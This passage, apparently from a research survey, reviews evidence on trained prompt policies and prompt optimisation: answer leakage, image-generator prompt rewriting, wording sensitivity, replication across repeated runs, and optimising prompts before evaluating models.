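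Harder mathematics leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the reward may not distinguish better prompts from worse ones. In *p1*, reinforcement learning on a full training set raised Qwen3-4B's score on IFBench, the instruction-following test, from 35.0% to 39.5%, and Qwen3-1.7B's from 24.5% to 32.0%. The same method made almost no difference on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. When *p1* trained on ten AIME questions one at a time, the reward rose most on those where success rates differed most between prompts.

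In *p1*, training on two carefully chosen questions raised the AIME 2025 score, so better prompts existed and training on the full set had failed to find them. This weakens the usual explanation for null results in mathematics, which Asawa and colleagues give for theirs, that the advisor had nothing to learn that would improve a strong model's mathematics. A null result may therefore reflect a noisy reward as well as a limit on what prompts can do.

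### Four runs that separate the explanations

A higher score could mean that the policy drew out an ability the task model already had or that it supplied the answer. Four runs on the same questions can help separate these explanations: the task model alone, the policy alone, the two together, and the task model with a hint the policy wrote for an unrelated question. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 100 for three hypothetical systems.

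| Run | General advice | Ready-made answers | Tailored hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task model alone | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Policy alone | 30 | 74 | 30 |
| Task model with its own hint | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Task model with an unrelated hint | 73 | 58 | 61 |

All three systems gain 15 points. In the "general advice" column, a hint written for a different question works almost as well as the right one, so the hints probably contain general instructions such as "check the units". The task model already had the ability, and one fixed prompt would do nearly as well. In the "ready-made answers" column, the policy scores 74 on its own and its hints don't help on other questions, so the task model is probably copying answers from the hints, a problem known as answer leakage.

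Interpreting the "tailored hints" column requires looking at individual questions. Suppose the hints correct 20 answers and spoil 5. If the policy alone solves 6 of those 20 questions, it does no better on them than on the whole set, and there is no sign of copying. If it solves 18, it is probably passing on answers whenever it has them. Even without copying, a hint may contain a fact that the task model lacks, such as a tax threshold. An experimenter can test whether the hint supplied the fact or was only a reminder by checking whether the task model can state it in a separate conversation.

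The best policy-alone comparison is the same small model trained directly on the task, because training a model to write hints may make it worse at giving answers.

In Asawa and colleagues' Kalamang experiments, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.4 when they trained it directly on the translations. GPT-4o mini scored 33.1 alone and 45.8 with a Qwen2.5-7B advisor. The small model alone therefore beat GPT-4o mini by 9.3 points, compared with 12.7 for the two models together, which supports the view that the advisor supplied most of the translation. However, they don't report the score of an advisor by itself.

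Other researchers have run parts of the test:

- **Policy alone.** The developers of Prompt-R1 ran this test, which showed that their small model did most of the mathematics itself.
- **Unrelated advice.** Asawa and colleagues came close to this test when they used their review-length advisor on mathematics problems, where it made no detectable difference. Agrawal and colleagues also used advice from other tasks, but only to set a threshold for training. They never sent it to the task model, so it can't show how unrelated advice affects results.
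- **A policy that can't see the question.** The developers of TEMPERA and GPS each trained one. TEMPERA's lost almost nothing on film reviews, which points to general advice.

### Prompts with no new information, and prompts with too much

The clearest evidence that a prompt can draw out existing ability comes from prompts that add no new information. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gave models the same prompt twice in a row. With reasoning off, repetition won 47 of 70 comparisons and lost none. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on a task called NameIndex rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the extra length alone wasn't the cause.

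In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a prompt search with GPT-5 on a legal task raised the number of correct answers from 44 to 47 out of 64 when the search had no access to the test questions. When the search received feedback on those questions, the number rose to 61. The 14 additional correct answers presumably came from information about the test.

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) examined an unusually successful prompt for the Web of Lies puzzles and found that the prompt search had added incorrect instructions that raised the score. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that a prompt describes the task correctly.

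### Image generation

Prompt policies can also write for image generators. In Promptist, an early system by Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, a GPT-2 policy with 117 million weights rewrites a user's request for Stable Diffusion. After a warm start on prompts written by people, PPO maximises

R = (aesthetic score after − before) + min(20s − 5.6, 0) − 0.2 · log( π / π₀ )

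where s measures how well the image matches the original request. A match above 0.28 earns nothing extra, and each 0.01 below it costs 0.2. The average aesthetic score rose from 5.47 with users' requests to 6.15 after the warm start and 6.26 after reinforcement learning, compared with 5.87 for prompts that people had engineered. The average match fell from 0.28 to 0.26, so the policy gave up some relevance for better-looking pictures. In the published examples, it leaves the request almost unchanged and adds style terms such as "digital painting" and "artstation". A fixed list of such terms might have achieved much of the gain.

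*JustLLMGRPO* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to turn text from radiology reports into prompts for a frozen generator of chest X-rays. Each image's score is a weighted sum of its match with the original text (0.45), agreement with the diagnostic labels (0.10) and realism (0.45). Δ is this score minus the score of an image made from the original text with the same random seed. The reward is 1 + Δ if the score improves, 0.1 if it falls by up to 0.03, and 0 if it falls further.

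| Prompt | Distance from real X-rays (lower is better) | Match with original text |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 54.2 | 0.695 |
| Rewritten by untrained Qwen | 27.6 | 0.609 |
| Rewritten by trained policy | 26.8 | 0.696 |

The untrained model achieved 97% of the improvement in realism, and training mainly restored the match with the original text. Rewriting worked largely by removing things a single image can't show. For example, the share of prompts with comparisons to earlier scans or other references to time fell from 51% to 13%. Since the rewrites mostly remove information, the gain must come from ability the generator already had. But the images became less varied by one measure, and realism got worse for nine of fourteen conditions when Cai and colleagues measured each separately. They also evaluated the system on their development set, which may make the results look better than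 they are.

*GDB-Reward* (Deganutti, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, in which the policy writes prompts for graphic designs. The policy raised the design score from 0.398 to 0.559 with the FLUX.1-dev generator and from 0.560 to 0.647 with the newer FLUX.2-dev. Lettering accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.64 with FLUX.1-dev but stayed at 0.87 with FLUX.2-dev, which left the policy less to fix.

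### How much wording still matters

Language models have improved, so results with older ones may overstate what a prompt policy can add today. *RLPE* tests trained policies with task models as recent as GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemma 4 26B, and Asawa and colleagues test them with the larger GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are graded. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 prompt wordings with seven models on six benchmarks. On school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across wordings when the grader compared the probabilities of the answer options, but only half a point when another language model judged the written answers. RLPrompt and TEMPERA also compared probabilities, so they may have less room to improve a model that can answer in its own words.

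But stable averages can hide changes on individual questions. In the same study, human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 difficult science questions. For 48% of them, at least one of the 12 wordings changed whether the answer was right. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) shows that such changes aren't all random. Four models, including GPT-4o, answered questions in seven equivalent wordings, five times each. Two answers were more likely to differ in correctness when the wordings differed than when the wording was the same. A per-question policy could use these differences if it could predict which wording suits which question.

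Wording has a larger effect when it changes what the model does. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) measured how much the accuracy gap between two models varied with the wording of the prompt. On questions about molecules, the median range was 17 points when the models had to decide whether to call a tool, and 2 points when they received the tool's reports automatically. Some wordings led models to call the tool less often, and models were almost always right when they did call it. A trained prompt can fix this kind of problem, where the models can use the tool but don't always call it.

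By contrast, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found no significant effect of prompt style on the American law school admission test. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8% under one condition and 98.6% under the other two. Because GPT-5 made only about a dozen errors, the test can't show whether a better prompt would help on harder questions.

### Do optimised prompts hold up when the experiment is repeated?

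Small gains can come from luck. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, GPT-4o-mini was given the same prompt in two runs and solved 4 of 30 competition problems in one and 3 in the other. Choosing the best of many prompts can inflate a gain further. In one *SPLICE* (2026) check, a prompt search gained 5.9 points on the questions it used to choose the prompt but 0.1 points on the others.

The broadest comparison with repeated runs is *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), which ran six prompt search methods on eight models, three times each. It started every search from a one-sentence instruction to find the best move and tested the resulting prompts on 559 unseen chess puzzles. One method didn't work with one of the models, which left 47 combinations.

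| Model | One-sentence prompt | Best method's average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 10.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 31.7% (original prompt kept) |

Fourteen of the 47 combinations beat the simple prompt by a statistically significant margin. Chance alone would produce about two, so some of the gains are real, but they occurred in only four of the eight models. No method improved GPT-5.6 Luna's average, and one that added solved examples lowered it to 23.2%. The better puzzle scores also didn't lead to significantly better moves against a chess engine.

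Other repeated experiments are more favourable. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) ran its search three times and each time got a clear gain of 0.079 to 0.130 on unseen topics. The prompt contained memorised material from the training questions, but this didn't help, since its gain on those questions was only 0.090, about the same as on new topics. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) also found consistent gains over three runs when Qwen3-32B checked claims against tables.

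All of these experiments used prompt search, so they provide stronger evidence about whether better fixed prompts exist than about whether a trained policy would find them. They suggest that an optimised prompt is worth trying but should be compared with a simple prompt on fresh questions, with several runs of each.

### Using optimised prompts to measure ability

If wording can hide what a model is able to do, an evaluator who wants to measure its full ability has a reason to optimise the prompt first. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) reports that doing so changed how models ranked on its tasks, although the searches weren't repeated to see how much the results varied. The ranking also changed in the chess results, where Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started more than five points behind GPT-5.6 Luna and finished two points ahead.

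Both studies searched for fixed prompts. An evaluator who used a policy trained to write a prompt for each question would also have to show that the ability belonged to the task model. On Kalamang, for example, the score with the advisor would greatly overstate how well GPT-4o mini can translate.
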